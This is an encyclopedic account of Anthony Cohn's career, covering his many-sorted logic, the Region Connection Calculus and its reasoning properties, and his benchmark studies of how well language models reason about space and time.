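# Anthony Cohn: career, spatial reasoning research and evaluation of language models

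## Education and posts at Warwick, Leeds and the Alan Turing Institute

Anthony (Tony) Cohn is a British computer scientist and Professor of Automated Reasoning at the University of Leeds. His main subject is qualitative spatial reasoning, which uses relations such as "touches" or "inside" instead of coordinates and measurements. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence describes him as one of the field's founders in *Distinguished Service Award 2024*. His best-known work is the Region Connection Calculus, a logic of relations between regions that he published with David Randell and Zhan Cui in 1992. Since 2023 he has also been testing whether AI language models can reason this way.

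His chair is named after automated reasoning, in which a program derives conclusions from formally stated premises. Automated reasoning depends on knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with expressing facts about the world in a formal language that programs can use. Given the statements "every lecturer is an employee" and "Ann is a lecturer" in such a language, a program can derive "Ann is an employee" by a fixed rule, and anyone can check the step.

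Developers train a large language model (LLM), such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, on large amounts of text, and it generates text in answer to a prompt. Nobody enters its facts one by one, and it doesn't derive each answer from an explicit rule, so researchers have to test whether it reasons correctly. LLMs are one kind of foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks.

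### Essex and many-sorted logic

Cohn went from Dr Challoner's Grammar School in Amersham to the University of Essex in 1972 and took a first-class BSc in Computing Science in 1975. He then worked for a year as a systems programmer at Marconi Research Labs in Great Baddow, the only non-academic job listed in his full *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). In 1976 he returned to Essex as a doctoral student on a Science Research Council grant. He studied under Pat Hayes, according to his University of Leeds staff profile, *Professor Anthony (Tony) G Cohn*. Hayes was then arguing that AI researchers should write down everyday knowledge of the physical world in logic, a project he called naive physics. Cohn left for a lectureship in 1979, and Essex awarded him the PhD in July 1983.

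The thesis is titled *Mechanising a Particularly Expressive Many Sorted Logic*. In ordinary first-order logic, the standard formal language for stating facts about objects, a variable such as x can stand for any object. Many-sorted logic divides objects into kinds, or sorts, and limits each variable to one sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Sorted Logic* (2022) illustrates this with Euclid's principle that exactly one straight line joins any two points. The formula is short when points and lines are separate sorts, but ordinary logic needs extra conditions ("if x is a point and y is a point, then there is a z such that z is a line...") and axioms to guarantee that points and lines exist.

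Sorts let a program that searches for proofs rule out senseless statements early. Suppose a problem involves three people, four towns and the relation "x lives in y". Without sorts, x and y can each be any of the seven things, which gives 49 statements, including "Leeds lives in Ann". If x ranges over people and y over towns, 12 remain. The reduction multiplies along a proof, so a pair of such statements allows 2,401 combinations without sorts and 144 with them. A real theorem prover matches formulas against each other and combines the ones that fit, rather than writing out every case. The effect is similar, because a clash of sorts blocks a senseless match before the program computes its consequences.

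Sorts make statements and searches shorter, but they do not let anyone prove something that ordinary logic cannot, since a routine translation puts the extra conditions back. In *Improving the Expressiveness of Many Sorted Logic*, Cohn (1983) objected that the standard formulations severely limited what a user could express. In his thesis work, he tried to keep the efficiency without those limits.

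In a rigid sorted logic, a function such as "the offspring of x" has one fixed sort, say "animal", so the information that a dog's offspring is a dog is lost. Cohn instead gave every symbol a sorting function, which computes the sort of the result from the sorts of the inputs. His variables have no declared sort. The program infers what x can stand for from where x occurs, so in "x lives in y", x must be a person. The sorts can form any lattice, an arrangement in which any two sorts have a smallest sort that covers both and a largest sort that falls under both. Cohn also allowed a term of a broad sort where a narrower one is expected. If barking takes dogs and Rex is known only to be an animal, "Rex barks" is ungrammatical in a strict logic but well formed in Cohn's, since Rex may turn out to be a dog.

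Truth values also have sorts, which are "true", "false" and "either true or false". If the sorting function for "lives in" returns "false" whenever a town is in first place, the program can reject "Leeds lives in Ann" without a proof. Cohn (1979), in *Mechanizing a Particularly Expressive Many Sorted Logic*, had already pointed out that truth values sometimes follow from sort information alone. For everything else he used resolution, which takes one statement containing a claim and another containing its denial, removes the claim and the denial, and joins what is left. By 1983 he could prove that his rules were sound, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete, meaning that they are enough to establish whatever follows from the premises.

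The logic was called LLAMA, decades before Meta gave almost the same name to a family of language models. In *On the Solution of Schubert's Steamroller in Many-Sorted Logic*, Cohn (1985) applied it to a puzzle that was then a favourite test for theorem provers. The puzzle concerns wolves, foxes, birds, caterpillars, snails and grain. Every animal likes to eat either all plants or all much smaller animals that eat some plants, and the program must prove that some animal eats a grain-eating animal. Although a person can solve it by hand, a program without sorts has to keep establishing that wolves are animals and grains are plants, which can make the search for a proof much longer. Christoph Walther had published the first machine solution a year earlier, also using a sorted logic.

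### Warwick and Leeds

Cohn was a lecturer in computer science at the University of Warwick from 1979 to 1989, and most of his research funding there was for work on many-sorted logic, the subject of his thesis. The Science and Engineering Research Council, then the main public funder of such work in Britain, gave him £56,283 in 1984 for "Very Expressive Many Sorted Inference Systems" and £62,636 in 1986 for "Exploring Many Sorted Logic". His one applied project, on expert systems for tooling design, received £83,300 from an industrial backer he does not name.

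In October 1989, a few months before he left Warwick, Cohn began work on a grant titled "Representation and Inference in a Naive Physics Theory of Space and Time". "Naive physics" was Hayes's phrase. The grant was worth £123,565, about twice as much as either of the logic grants. Cohn had been interested in qualitative reasoning since at least 1986, when he and Hayes gave a joint tutorial on it at the European AI conference. Randell and Cui, who wrote the 1992 paper on the Region Connection Calculus with Cohn, both worked as his research assistants during the three years of the grant.

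Cohn kept working on sorts after he began his research on space. Small visiting grants between 1990 and 1993 paid for Alan Frisch of the University of Illinois to work with him on many-sorted problems. In 1992 the journal *Computers and Mathematics with Applications* published two consecutive articles by Cohn, both of which are among the selected papers in his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). One is about completing hierarchies of sorts. The other, written with Randell, is about using lattices in a theory of space and time, whereas Cohn's thesis had used a lattice to organise kinds of thing.

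Cohn moved to Leeds in 1990 as a senior lecturer in the School of Computer Studies. He became Reader in Automated Reasoning in 1993 (one rank below professor in the British system) and has been Professor of Automated Reasoning since 1996. The University of Leeds noted in *Professor Anthony Cohn wins the 2015 Donald E. Walker Distinguished Service Award* that the post is a personal chair. A university creates such a chair for a particular person.

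At Leeds, Cohn founded a research group on knowledge representation and reasoning, specialising in qualitative reasoning about space and time. By April 2024 he had supervised more than thirty PhD students to completion, many jointly with colleagues. Some stayed at Leeds, including Brandon Bennett, who was on Cohn's research staff from 1995 to 2003, took his PhD in 1998 and was a co-investigator on Cohn's grants by 2005. Cohn has taught operating systems and compilers as well as AI.

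He also held leadership posts at Leeds from 1990 to 2022, except between 2004 and 2009. He directed the Centre for Theoretical Computer Science from 1992 to 1998, after two years as its deputy director, and was Director of Research for the computing school from 1995 to 1999. He was Head of the School of Computing from 1999 to 2004. He directed the Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Biological Systems from 2009 to 2016 and was the school's Director of Research and Innovation from 2016 to 2022.

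Cohn's visiting posts have mostly been in China. After an honorary adjunct professorship at the University of Technology Sydney (2012–14), he became a Distinguished Visiting Professor at Tongji University in Shanghai in 2017. He later held shorter appointments at Qingdao University of Science and Technology and at Shandong University, both ending in 2022. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026), a May 2026 paper on testing language models, still lists Tongji as one of his three affiliations.

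### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, in London, is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Academics who keep their university jobs do much of its research. The University of Leeds has been a partner since 2018. In *Research Areas*, the university lists Cohn and his colleague David Hogg as Turing Fellows, the institute's title for university academics with a part-time affiliation.

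Cohn dates his Turing fellowship from 2018 to 2023 in his list of posts, but the list of grants in the same document shows Turing Fellow funding from 1 October 2018 to 30 September 2022. The funding was for 5% of his salary, or about £60,000, which corresponds to roughly one working day a month. Cohn does not explain the difference in dates. The funding may have ended in September 2022 while he kept the title until his next Turing appointment began in April 2023.

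In 2022 the institute announced that it would add basic AI research to its work on applications and policy, beginning with foundation models, game theory and probabilistic programming. Cohn's next appointment, a much larger one, was to direct the work on foundation models in collaboration with the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nigel Shadbolt. He set out the plan in *Senior Research Associate at the Alan Turing Institute* (Cohn, 2023), a job notice he sent to a mailing list for knowledge representation researchers in February 2023. The institute could not afford to build its own model, so it would try to become expert in measuring what other people's models could do. Cohn complained that models of the GPT-3 generation "fail on apparently simple tasks, in unpredictable ways".

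The new researcher would examine how far such models could manage commonsense reasoning, including naive physics, space and time, agency and causality. These topics are close to those Hayes and his students had worked on in the 1970s and 1980s. Cohn had a set of problems with known right answers that he could now try on a new kind of system, though he had not retrained as a machine-learning specialist.

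Leeds seconded Cohn to the Alan Turing Institute from 1 April 2023 to 31 March 2026, under a £288,000 grant titled "Evaluation of the capabilities of Large Language Models: Commonsense Reasoning". The secondment took up half his time, according to the University of Leeds, and he kept his chair. His title at the institute was Foundation Models Lead. In April 2024, Cohn gave the dates of this role as 2023–2026, so the end date was still a plan.

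With the role, Cohn received a further £80,000 from the institute for a project on "disruptive technologies" that ran until August 2024, and $20,000 in cloud computing credits from Microsoft Research for experiments on commonsense reasoning. He is also a co-investigator on a £483,016 Turing project, led by Pranava Madhyastha, that combines language models with probabilistic logic programming. The project was due to end on 31 August 2026, five months after the secondment.

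His role since March 2026 is less clear. In the May 2026 paper, Cohn still lists the Turing as an affiliation, alongside Leeds and Tongji, and acknowledges support from the Turing's Fundamental Research area. This is good evidence that he still has a tie to the institute, but not that he still holds a post there, because authors often list the institution where they did the work, and Cohn and Blackwell were already gathering material for the paper in January, during the secondment.

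The passage about the secondment in Cohn's University of Leeds profile probably dates from 2023. In May 2026 it still described him as Foundation Models Lead, on secondment for half his time, but it also gave "GPT and Bard" as examples of language models, and Google retired the name Bard in February 2024. The passage is therefore weak evidence that the institute renewed the secondment. Cohn was probably still a Leeds professor with a Turing affiliation in May 2026, but his title at the institute after March is uncertain.

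The research continued, and the programme of the August 2026 Spatial Cognition conference includes a paper by Cohn, Blackwell and three colleagues on whether language models can reason about the spatial relations between parts of the body.

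## The Region Connection Calculus and the research built on it

### Reasoning without coordinates

Most programs that deal with space store places as coordinates and answer questions by arithmetic. To check whether the Thames is in Britain, a geographic information system (the software behind digital maps) can compare the line of the river with the outline of the country. *Order in Space* gives a shorter way: the Thames passes through London and London is in Britain, so the Thames is in Britain. Strictly, this proves only that part of the river is in Britain, but it needs no geometry and works without coordinates.

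Bennett, Cohn's colleague at Leeds, argued in his doctoral thesis that numbers suit a precise description of one definite situation, but that much useful spatial information only identifies a type of situation. For example, "the keys are in the drawer" is true of endlessly many arrangements of keys and drawer, but a program that needs coordinates has to pick one of them.

In the 1980s some AI researchers doubted that a general alternative existed. They could already reason qualitatively about a single quantity, such as the level of water in a tank, because its values are ordered, so if a is below b and b is below c, then a is below c. Kenneth Forbus and colleagues argued in 1986 that two or three dimensions have no such order, and that almost nothing weaker than numbers would do for space, a claim they called the poverty conjecture. Cohn and Renz (2008), in *Qualitative Spatial Representation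 and Reasoning*, show that describing each axis separately can give the wrong answer. A small square in the notch of an L-shaped room is outside the room, but it lies within the room's extent on both axes, so the separate descriptions suggest that it is inside.

### Connection and the eight relations

Randell, Cui and Cohn set out their alternative in *A Spatial Logic Based on Regions and Connection* (1992). Their basic objects are regions, not points, and they leave only one relation undefined, C(x,y), read as "x connects with y". Its two axioms are that every region connects with itself and that if x connects with y, then y connects with x.

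The idea of starting from connection comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, and Bowman Clarke turned it into a formal system in the 1980s. Clarke distinguished regions that include their boundaries from regions that do not. Randell and Cohn followed him closely in 1989, but the 1992 paper drops the distinction. In his *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning* lecture slides, Cohn asks what happens to the dividing surface when someone breaks a stick in half. There is no more reason to assign it to one half than to the other, and the choice makes no physical difference. In the 1992 paper, two regions connect if there is no distance between them or, in topological terms, if they share a point when their boundaries are included.

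This also removed an oddity of Clarke's system, in which a disc without its edge is a proper part of the disc with its edge, yet no region is left over when the first is subtracted from the second. In the 1992 theory, a proper part always leaves a remainder.

According to *Qualitative Simulation Based On A Logic Of Space And Time* (Cui, Cohn and Randell, 1992), the Leeds group wrote the theory in LLAMA, the many-sorted logic from Cohn's thesis. Sorts were useful because some operations on regions do not always have a result. For example, the complement of a region is everything outside it, so the whole universe has no complement.

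The calculus defines its other relations in terms of connection. A region x is part of y, written P(x,y), if every region that connects with x also connects with y. For example, a kitchen is part of a house because every region that connects with the kitchen also connects with the house. If a corner of the kitchen stuck out of the house, some small region in that corner would connect with the kitchen but not with the house, so the kitchen would not be part of the house. Two regions overlap, written O(x,y), if some region is part of both. A region x is a proper part of y if x is part of y but y is not part of x.

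These notions are enough for the eight relations of RCC-8:

| Relation between x and y | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DC, disconnected | x does not connect with y | Iceland and Japan |
| EC, externally connected | x connects with y, but they do not overlap | Bavaria and Austria |
| PO, partially overlapping | x and y overlap, but neither is part of the other | Turkey and Europe |
| EQ, equal | each is part of the other | Singapore the city and Singapore the country |
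| TPP, tangential proper part | x is a proper part of y, and some region is externally connected to both | Bavaria and Germany |
| NTPP, non-tangential proper part | x is a proper part of y, and no region is externally connected to both | Thuringia and Germany |
| TPPi | y is a tangential proper part of x | Germany and Bavaria |
| NTPPi | y is a non-tangential proper part of x | Germany and Thuringia |

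The definition of TPP, the least obvious one, expresses "reaches the edge" without mentioning edges. Austria touches both Bavaria and Germany from outside, so Bavaria must reach the German border. Thuringia is surrounded only by other German states, so anything that touches it from outside overlaps Germany.

Exactly one of the eight relations holds between any two regions. Max Egenhofer, working on geographic databases, reached the same eight from a different starting point. He asked whether the interior, boundary and exterior of one region intersect those of another, which gives nine yes-or-no answers and 512 conceivable patterns. For flat, one-piece regions without holes, only eight patterns can occur, and they match the RCC-8 relations. This agreement is fairly good evidence that the eight relations are not an accident of how RCC-8 was defined. RCC-8 applies more widely, since its regions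 can have holes or several pieces.

### Composition

Suppose a café terrace x touches a pond y from outside, written EC(x,y), and the pond lies strictly inside a park z, written NTPP(y,z). Which relations can hold between the terrace and the park?

The terrace connects with the pond, which is part of the park, so by the definition of part the terrace also connects with the park. This excludes DC. If the terrace only touched the park from outside, it would be externally connected to both the pond and the park. That would make the pond a tangential part of the park, contrary to what we assumed, which excludes EC. If the park were part of the terrace, the pond would be too, and the pond and terrace would overlap. But they only touch, which excludes EQ, TPPi and NTPPi.

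The remaining relations, PO, TPP and NTPP, are all possible. The terrace may extend beyond the park fence into the street, run exactly up to the fence, or stop short of it. *Interpreting Topological Logics Over Euclidean Spaces* (2010) gives the same inference as an example of what RCC-8 can express.

A composition table stores the answers to all such questions. It has one row for each relation between x and y and one column for each relation between y and z, so the table for RCC-8 has 64 entries. A program can look up an inference instead of proving it. Bennett considered this important because the 1992 theory is very expressive but extremely hard to reason in directly.

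The table can also reveal contradictions. Suppose another record puts the terrace strictly inside the grounds of a school, and the school grounds only border the park. The entry for NTPP followed by EC is DC, so the terrace and the park are disconnected. But the earlier inference through the pond allowed only PO, TPP or NTPP. DC is not among them, so at least one record must be wrong. The standard procedure, called path-consistency, checks every group of three regions this way, removes the relations the table excludes, and repeats until nothing changes.

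Many entries allow more than one relation, however. In the table in *On the Complexity of Qualitative Spatial Reasoning* (Renz and Nebel, 1998), 27 of the 64 entries contain a single relation, and 15 of those are trivial because one of the two given relations is equality. Three entries exclude nothing. If x partially overlaps y and y partially overlaps z, for instance, x and z can stand in any of the eight relations. Long chains of inference therefore tend to lose information, although a second chain linking the same two regions can restore some of it.

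### Regions that move

Composition concerns a single moment. For change over time, the calculus has a conceptual neighbourhood, which lists the relations that can directly follow a given one when regions move or deform continuously. Two disconnected regions must touch before they overlap, so EC is a neighbour of DC and PO is not. If a camera records DC and then PO, it has missed a moment of contact. A less obvious direct step is from EQ to NTPP, which occurs when a balloon that exactly fills a box shrinks on all sides at once.

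Cui, Cohn and Randell used these rules in a program that simulates an amoeba eating. The food starts disconnected from the amoeba, touches it, partially overlaps it, becomes a tangential part and ends up strictly inside. Given a description of the starting state, the program forms every combination of permitted next relations between the objects. It discards those that the composition table rules out or that break the user's rules, such as "the nucleus is always part of the cell" or "food that the amoeba has ingested stays inside". Other rules let objects appear and disappear, as when a vacuole forms round the food.

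The result is a tree in which each path is one possible history. The program does not represent speeds or forces, so it cannot calculate which histories are likely or how long a step takes.

### What the calculus cannot do

The two axioms do not fully define connection, because they are also true of other relations, such as "is within a mile of". Every house is within a mile of itself, and if Ann's house is within a mile of Bob's, Bob's is within a mile of Ann's. The intended meaning has to come from the interpretation or from further axioms. In *Mereotopological Connection*, Cohn and Varzi (2003) compared different interpretations of connection and their consequences, including theories that count boundaries as objects and theories that leave them out.

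Under a further axiom of the 1992 theory, every region has a non-tangential proper part, so there are no smallest regions. This suits continuous space but not a digital image, where nothing is smaller than a pixel. The 1992 paper also considered how to build a version with smallest regions, and other researchers later generalised the theory to cover discrete space.

Cohn and Renz explain that the entries in the composition table are "weak" compositions. They list every relation that can occur in some arrangement of regions, but they don't guarantee that a suitable middle region exists in each particular case. For example, a doughnut and its hole in a flat plane are externally connected (EC), and the table lists EC as a possible result of composing EC with EC. But as Ivo Düntsch pointed out, no third region touches both the doughnut and the hole from outside, because the doughnut surrounds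 the hole completely.

Full first-order reasoning about connection is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every question in it. RCC-8 avoids this by restricting itself to relations between named regions. The standard problem is to decide whether a set of such statements is consistent, meaning that some arrangement of regions would make them all true. A program can decide this quickly if every statement names exactly one of the eight relations. But people often know only that x is "DC or EC" to y, and the eight relations give 256 such combinations.

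Renz and Nebel proved that the problem is NP-complete when all 256 relations are available. Every known method that solves all cases relies on a search that can grow exponentially with the number of regions. Their proof translates a puzzle known to be hard into a spatial problem. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that no listed group of three has the same value throughout. Renz and Nebel represent "true" as "x is a proper part of y" and "false" as "y is a proper part of x", and arrange the regions for each group in a ring of three. If all three relations ran the same way round the ring, a region would be a proper part of itself, which is impossible. A fast method for the spatial problem would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

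They also found a large subset of the relations for which the problem is no longer hard. It contains all eight basic relations and, by the count in Jonsson and Drakengren (1997), 148 of the 256 combinations. Within it, path-consistency always gives the right answer, in time that grows with the cube of the number of regions. The subset is maximal, so adding any other combination makes the problem hard again. Renz (1999), in *Maximal Tractable Fragments of the Region Connection Calculus*, found two more such subsets and proved that no others contain all the basic relations.

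The tractable subsets also help with problems that fall outside them. A search program can split a combination of relations that is not in a tractable subset into a few pieces that are, instead of trying up to eight basic relations one by one. Cohn and Renz report that programs using this method solved most of the hardest randomly generated problems very efficiently. The NP-completeness result therefore limits what anyone can guarantee, but it is not much of an obstacle in ordinary use.

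### Video, robots and buried pipes

In the work described so far, someone gives the program the spatial relations it reasons about. With video, the program has to derive them from the output of object-tracking software, which makes mistakes. Krishna Dubba, Cohn, David Hogg and two colleagues (2015) tried to learn rules for recognising events from such data. One of their test cases was video of ground crews servicing aircraft between flights.

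The team first reduced each video to qualitative relations between the tracked objects over time. They then used inductive logic programming, in which a program receives examples and background facts in logic and searches for general rules that fit them. The learned rules were fairly simple, and they recognised events more effectively than a hand-written set. In *Some Connections between Qualitative Spatial Reasoning and Machine Learning*, Cohn attributes the difference to noise, since the learning program had trained on faulty tracking data and the hand-written rules made no allowance for it. This makes the comparison a weaker test of what a careful human author could do. Cohn does not report the scores. The team also used a built-in theory of space to help correct the learned rules when the training data were faulty.

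The relations may also not match the words people use. Naming a relation "inside" in a program doesn't guarantee that it fits what English speakers call "inside". A single word can also have several senses, as "on" does in "book on a table", "balloon on the ceiling" and "picture on the wall".

Alomari, Li, Hogg and Cohn (2022) developed OLAV, a system that forms concepts from what a robot senses, including spatial relations, properties of objects and actions. It links words and short phrases to those concepts and works out a grammar for the language people use to describe the scene. The robot can use this grammar to interpret commands it has not met before. OLAV learns as the data arrive, without storing everything it has seen. Cohn describes it as the first system to do all of this together, but he gives no figure for how often it interprets commands correctly.

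Cohn also worked separately on buried pipes and cables, research with a more immediate use. Road crews need to know what lies under a street before they dig, but the records belong to many different utilities. Two research projects, Mapping the Underworld and VISTA, led to VAULT, a single database of the records for the whole of Scotland that crews can consult. The aim is to avoid damage to other services, danger to workers and needless disruption, according to the University of Leeds' *Artificial Intelligence expert made Fellow of Royal Academy of Engineering*. Cohn also worked on a device that combines several sensors to map buried pipes and cables more accurately.

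The University of Leeds calls VAULT the world's first system to deliver integrated utility records nationwide in real time, and lists two industry awards for it from 2012, one for avoiding damage. Neither account gives accident numbers from before and after VAULT was introduced, so it is hard to tell how much damage it has prevented.

The 1992 paper remains Cohn's most influential work. Cohn and Blackwell, who use RCC-8 and other calculi to test language models, reported that it had 3,372 citations on Google Scholar in January 2026. Randell, Cui and Cohn presented the paper at KR, the main international conference on knowledge representation. In 2020 the conference gave it the Test-of-Time award for a classic paper, according to the University of Leeds' *Qualitative Spatial Representation and Reasoning*.

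## Testing language models on spatial reasoning since 2023

By early 2023 several research groups were claiming that language models could reason. In a 2024 keynote, Cohn explained why he wanted to test this claim on spatial reasoning. People need spatial reasoning to act in the physical world, but a language model has no body, so it would have to learn it from text. There were also few good tests, and the composition tables of RCC-8 and similar calculi could supply some.

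However, the models' training data probably included the papers on these calculi, so a correct answer might come from memory rather than reasoning. Most of Cohn's later tests include some attempt to distinguish the two.

### Two early tests of ChatGPT

The first study appeared in April 2023, the month Cohn's secondment to the Turing began. In *Dialectical language model evaluation*, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo (2023) questioned ChatGPT and Google's Bard much as in an oral exam, using follow-up questions to check whether the answers were consistent. They looked for failures rather than calculating an average score. An average can hide what a model cannot do, and a good score means little if the test questions were in the training data.

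In one exchange they described three points to the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, with b to the left of c and d to the right. It correctly replied that b and d are on opposite sides of c. When they asked whether b is to the left or right of d, it replied that this was impossible to determine. It also answered that a larger circle can be moved to fit entirely inside a smaller one.

These are elementary mistakes, but the study can't show how common they were. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo chose the questions by hand and printed the GPT-3.5 answers because that version failed more often. Some questions also got better answers in a fresh conversation.

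The second study, Cohn's *An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8* (2023), was systematic. Cohn gave ChatGPT-4 English definitions of the eight relations and asked for 49 entries of the composition table, leaving out the trivial ones that involve EQ. The first question was which relations can hold between x and z if x is disconnected from y and y is disconnected from z. ChatGPT-4 answered that x and z must be disconnected or just touching, but all eight relations are possible. For example, Paris and France are both disconnected from Iceland, but Paris is inside France.

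Cohn counted each of the eight relations in each of the 49 entries as a separate judgement, and ChatGPT-4 got 71.94% of the 392 judgements right. This measure is generous, since a blank answer to every question would have scored about 55%. Only 11 entries were completely correct.

To test whether ChatGPT-4 was relying on memory, Cohn repeated the experiment with an X in front of every relation name and no mention of RCC-8. The score fell to 67.09%, but he could not tell whether the renaming or chance was responsible. The renaming did little to disguise the relations. When he mistyped one of the new names, ChatGPT-4 suggested the one he meant. The published counts are also inconsistent, implying 134 possible relations in the correct table for the first run and 167 in the same table for the second. The five-point drop is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on memory.

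ChatGPT-4 did better on conceptual neighbourhoods, with five errors in 56 judgements. One error was its answer that partially overlapping regions can become disconnected without first touching. The model had correctly ruled out the reverse change.

Cohn predicted that language models would keep struggling with the more complex spatial tasks "at least for the foreseeable future". He then extended the RCC-8 test to six models with Robert Blackwell, a Turing researcher who became his main collaborator on this work. In *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* (2024), they again found that the models were reasonably accurate, but less so when they disguised the names of the relations.

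### Language models as translators

A language model can also translate the English into logical statements and leave the reasoning to a symbolic reasoner, a program that works out the answer by applying fixed rules. Li, Hogg and Cohn studied this method in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using StepGame, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that Shi, Zhang and Lipani published in 2022. Each StepGame story describes the relative positions of objects, and the question is about two of them, which may be up to ten steps apart.

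The symbolic reasoner treats each relation as a move on a grid. Suppose A is to the upper right of B, and B is to the left of C. B is one square left of C, and A is one square right and one square up from B, so A is directly above C. This works because StepGame treats every step as one square. In ordinary English, "left of" gives no distance, so A could be directly above C or above and to either side of it.

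Li and colleagues first had to repair the benchmark. Of its 214 sentence templates, 14 were wrong, and some described the reverse of the intended relation. Stories with more steps contain more sentences, so the share of faulty questions rose from about 8% at one step to 54% at ten. Earlier studies had therefore scored models against many wrong answers.

On the corrected questions, GPT-4 by itself answered 100% correctly when they took one reasoning step, but only 25% when they took ten. When GPT-3, an older model, only translated the questions and the symbolic reasoner solved them, there were two errors in 1,000 questions. Both were translation errors, in which GPT-3 rendered a position between 2 and 3 on a clock face as "right" instead of "upper right". Li and colleagues got a perfect score only by removing the language model and matching each sentence to known templates, a method that fails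 when the wording changes.

GPT-4 also did much better with more detailed instructions. When Li and colleagues had it build the chain of objects first and then calculate each position in turn, its score on ten-step questions rose from 25% to 95%. They used only 20 questions for each number of steps, so these figures are rough. But much of GPT-4's difficulty evidently came from organising the steps, since it could carry them out when guided.

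Translation remains an unsolved problem even at two errors in 1,000, because one mistranslated sentence can make the whole answer wrong and longer problems have more sentences. If a model translates 99% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all ten sentences of a story right about 90% of the time, but all 100 sentences of a longer one only about 37% of the time.

In *DecompSR* (2025), McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, including Cohn, built a benchmark of more than five million questions that can test this. Its stories run to 100 steps, and the path between the two objects never crosses itself, so a 100-step question needs all 100 steps, whereas some of StepGame's ten-step questions had shortcuts. The models handled changes of language fairly well, although they did worse in Swedish than in English or Hindi. They had more trouble with longer chains and with invented words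 for directions. Cohn and Blackwell later pointed out that accuracy also fell with length when the model only translated for a symbolic reasoner.

### Compass directions

Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, tried a more everyday task than StepGame's rather artificial grid. In a typical question, you are walking south along the east shore of a lake and must say which direction the lake is in. The answer is west, whichever way you are walking. They generated 5,760 such questions from six templates by varying the directions, the grammatical person and the means of travel, which ranged from walking to unicycling.

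The best of eight models, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered 59.5% of the questions correctly. Random guessing among the eight compass directions would give 12.5%. All the models scored above 80% on a separate set of 100 easier questions, such as which way you are facing when you watch the sun set.

A year later, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) reported results for 28 models. The best score was now 92%, by OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The improvement is real, but the prompt probably exaggerated it. Cohn and Blackwell told the models to reply with the answer only and ended the prompt with "No yapping". These instructions may have kept the older models from working step by step, and Cohn and Blackwell advise against using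 the phrase again.

Accuracy still varied with details that should not matter, such as whether the traveller was "he" or "she". In the hardest template, you are walking east along the south side of a road that runs from east to west, and the question is in which direction the road is. The intended answer is north, but o1 got only 55% of the road questions right. Cohn and Blackwell accept that the wording is ambiguous, because a reader could think the question is which way the road runs.

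GPT-4.5 answered every road question incorrectly and every other question correctly. Cohn and Blackwell found this suspicious and wondered whether OpenAI had trained the model on their benchmark. That would explain the perfect scores but not the failures, since a model that had learned the answers should have answered the road questions correctly too. The ambiguous wording of the road questions may better explain the failures. GPT-4.5 gave a direction along the road in 91% of its answers to these questions and repeated the description of the road in the rest.

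### QSTRBench

In May 2026 Cohn and Blackwell published QSTRBench, their largest test so far. It covers nine calculi, three about time and six about space. The simplest has only the relations "earlier", "same time" and "later", while others deal with compass directions or regions. Together, the nine calculi have 102 relations. Models must give each relation's conceptual neighbours and its converse (if x is inside y, how is y related to x?). Another 1,602 questions test compositions, for a total of 1,806.

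Each question goes into a new chat, together with definitions of the relations in English. If four relations are possible, the model must name exactly those four to get credit. Cohn and Blackwell gave partial credit in their 2024 test of RCC-8, but they now consider that too generous, because existing symbolic reasoners would get every question right once someone had put it into logical form.

The team tested 32 models, and all did better than guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from January 2024, scored 6%, while GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 92% on its high reasoning setting, which lets it do more work before it answers. Cohn's 2023 forecast did not hold for long. But no model got everything right, and the two small models the team ran on its own hardware scored lowest.

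Models seem to do much better when they work through a question at length. GPT-5 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.2 on its default setting 0.89, but GPT-5.1, released between them, scored only 0.22. OpenAI had designed GPT-5.1 to adjust how long it worked on a question to the question's difficulty. In this test it answered almost at once, averaging 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with 4,149 for GPT-5.

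The overall score depends heavily on a few parts of the benchmark. Compositions make up 89% of the questions, and two of the nine calculi supply two-thirds of them. One of the two is RCC-22, the hardest of the nine. It refines RCC-8 by also recording whether one region lies within another's hollows. In RCC-8, tea in a cup and the table under the cup have the same relation to the cup, since both touch it from outside. RCC-22 distinguishes them because the tea is in the cup's hollow.

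GPT-5.2 on its high setting answered 78% of the RCC-22 questions correctly, averaged over three runs, but only 67% correctly in all three. The second figure would also be 78% if the model had failed on the same questions every time, and about 47% if each answer had independently had a 78% chance of being right. So most of the failures were persistent, but a good part of the score came from questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that it may have been guessing, though it can't have been guessing blindly, since a composition question in RCC-22 has more than four million possible answers.

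One persistent error was in RCC-5, a much simpler calculus that ignores boundaries and has only five relations: discrete (no shared part), partial overlap, proper part, its converse, and equal. When asked which relations can directly follow partial overlap, GPT-5.2 on its high setting answered "discrete", "proper part" and the converse of proper part in all three runs, wrongly leaving out "equal".

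"Equal" belongs in the answer because two partly overlapping coins of the same size become equal when one slides exactly over the other. Until then, each coin has a sliver that sticks out, so they still partially overlap. Neither is ever a "proper part" of the other, because they are the same size. GPT-5.2 also omitted "equal" in RCC-8. ChatGPT-4 had included "equal" when Cohn asked it the same question in 2023, but it wrongly added "disconnected".

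If x is related to y in some way and y equals z, then x is related to z in the same way. Only four of the 32 models got every composition of this kind right.

Cohn and Blackwell ran models three times where they could afford to, because a model can answer the same question differently even with its randomness setting at zero. They ran many models only once, so small differences in rank mean little. They also published every request and response, following the advice of a 2023 *Science* article that Cohn co-wrote, so anyone who prefers partial credit can re-mark the answers without paying to run the models again.

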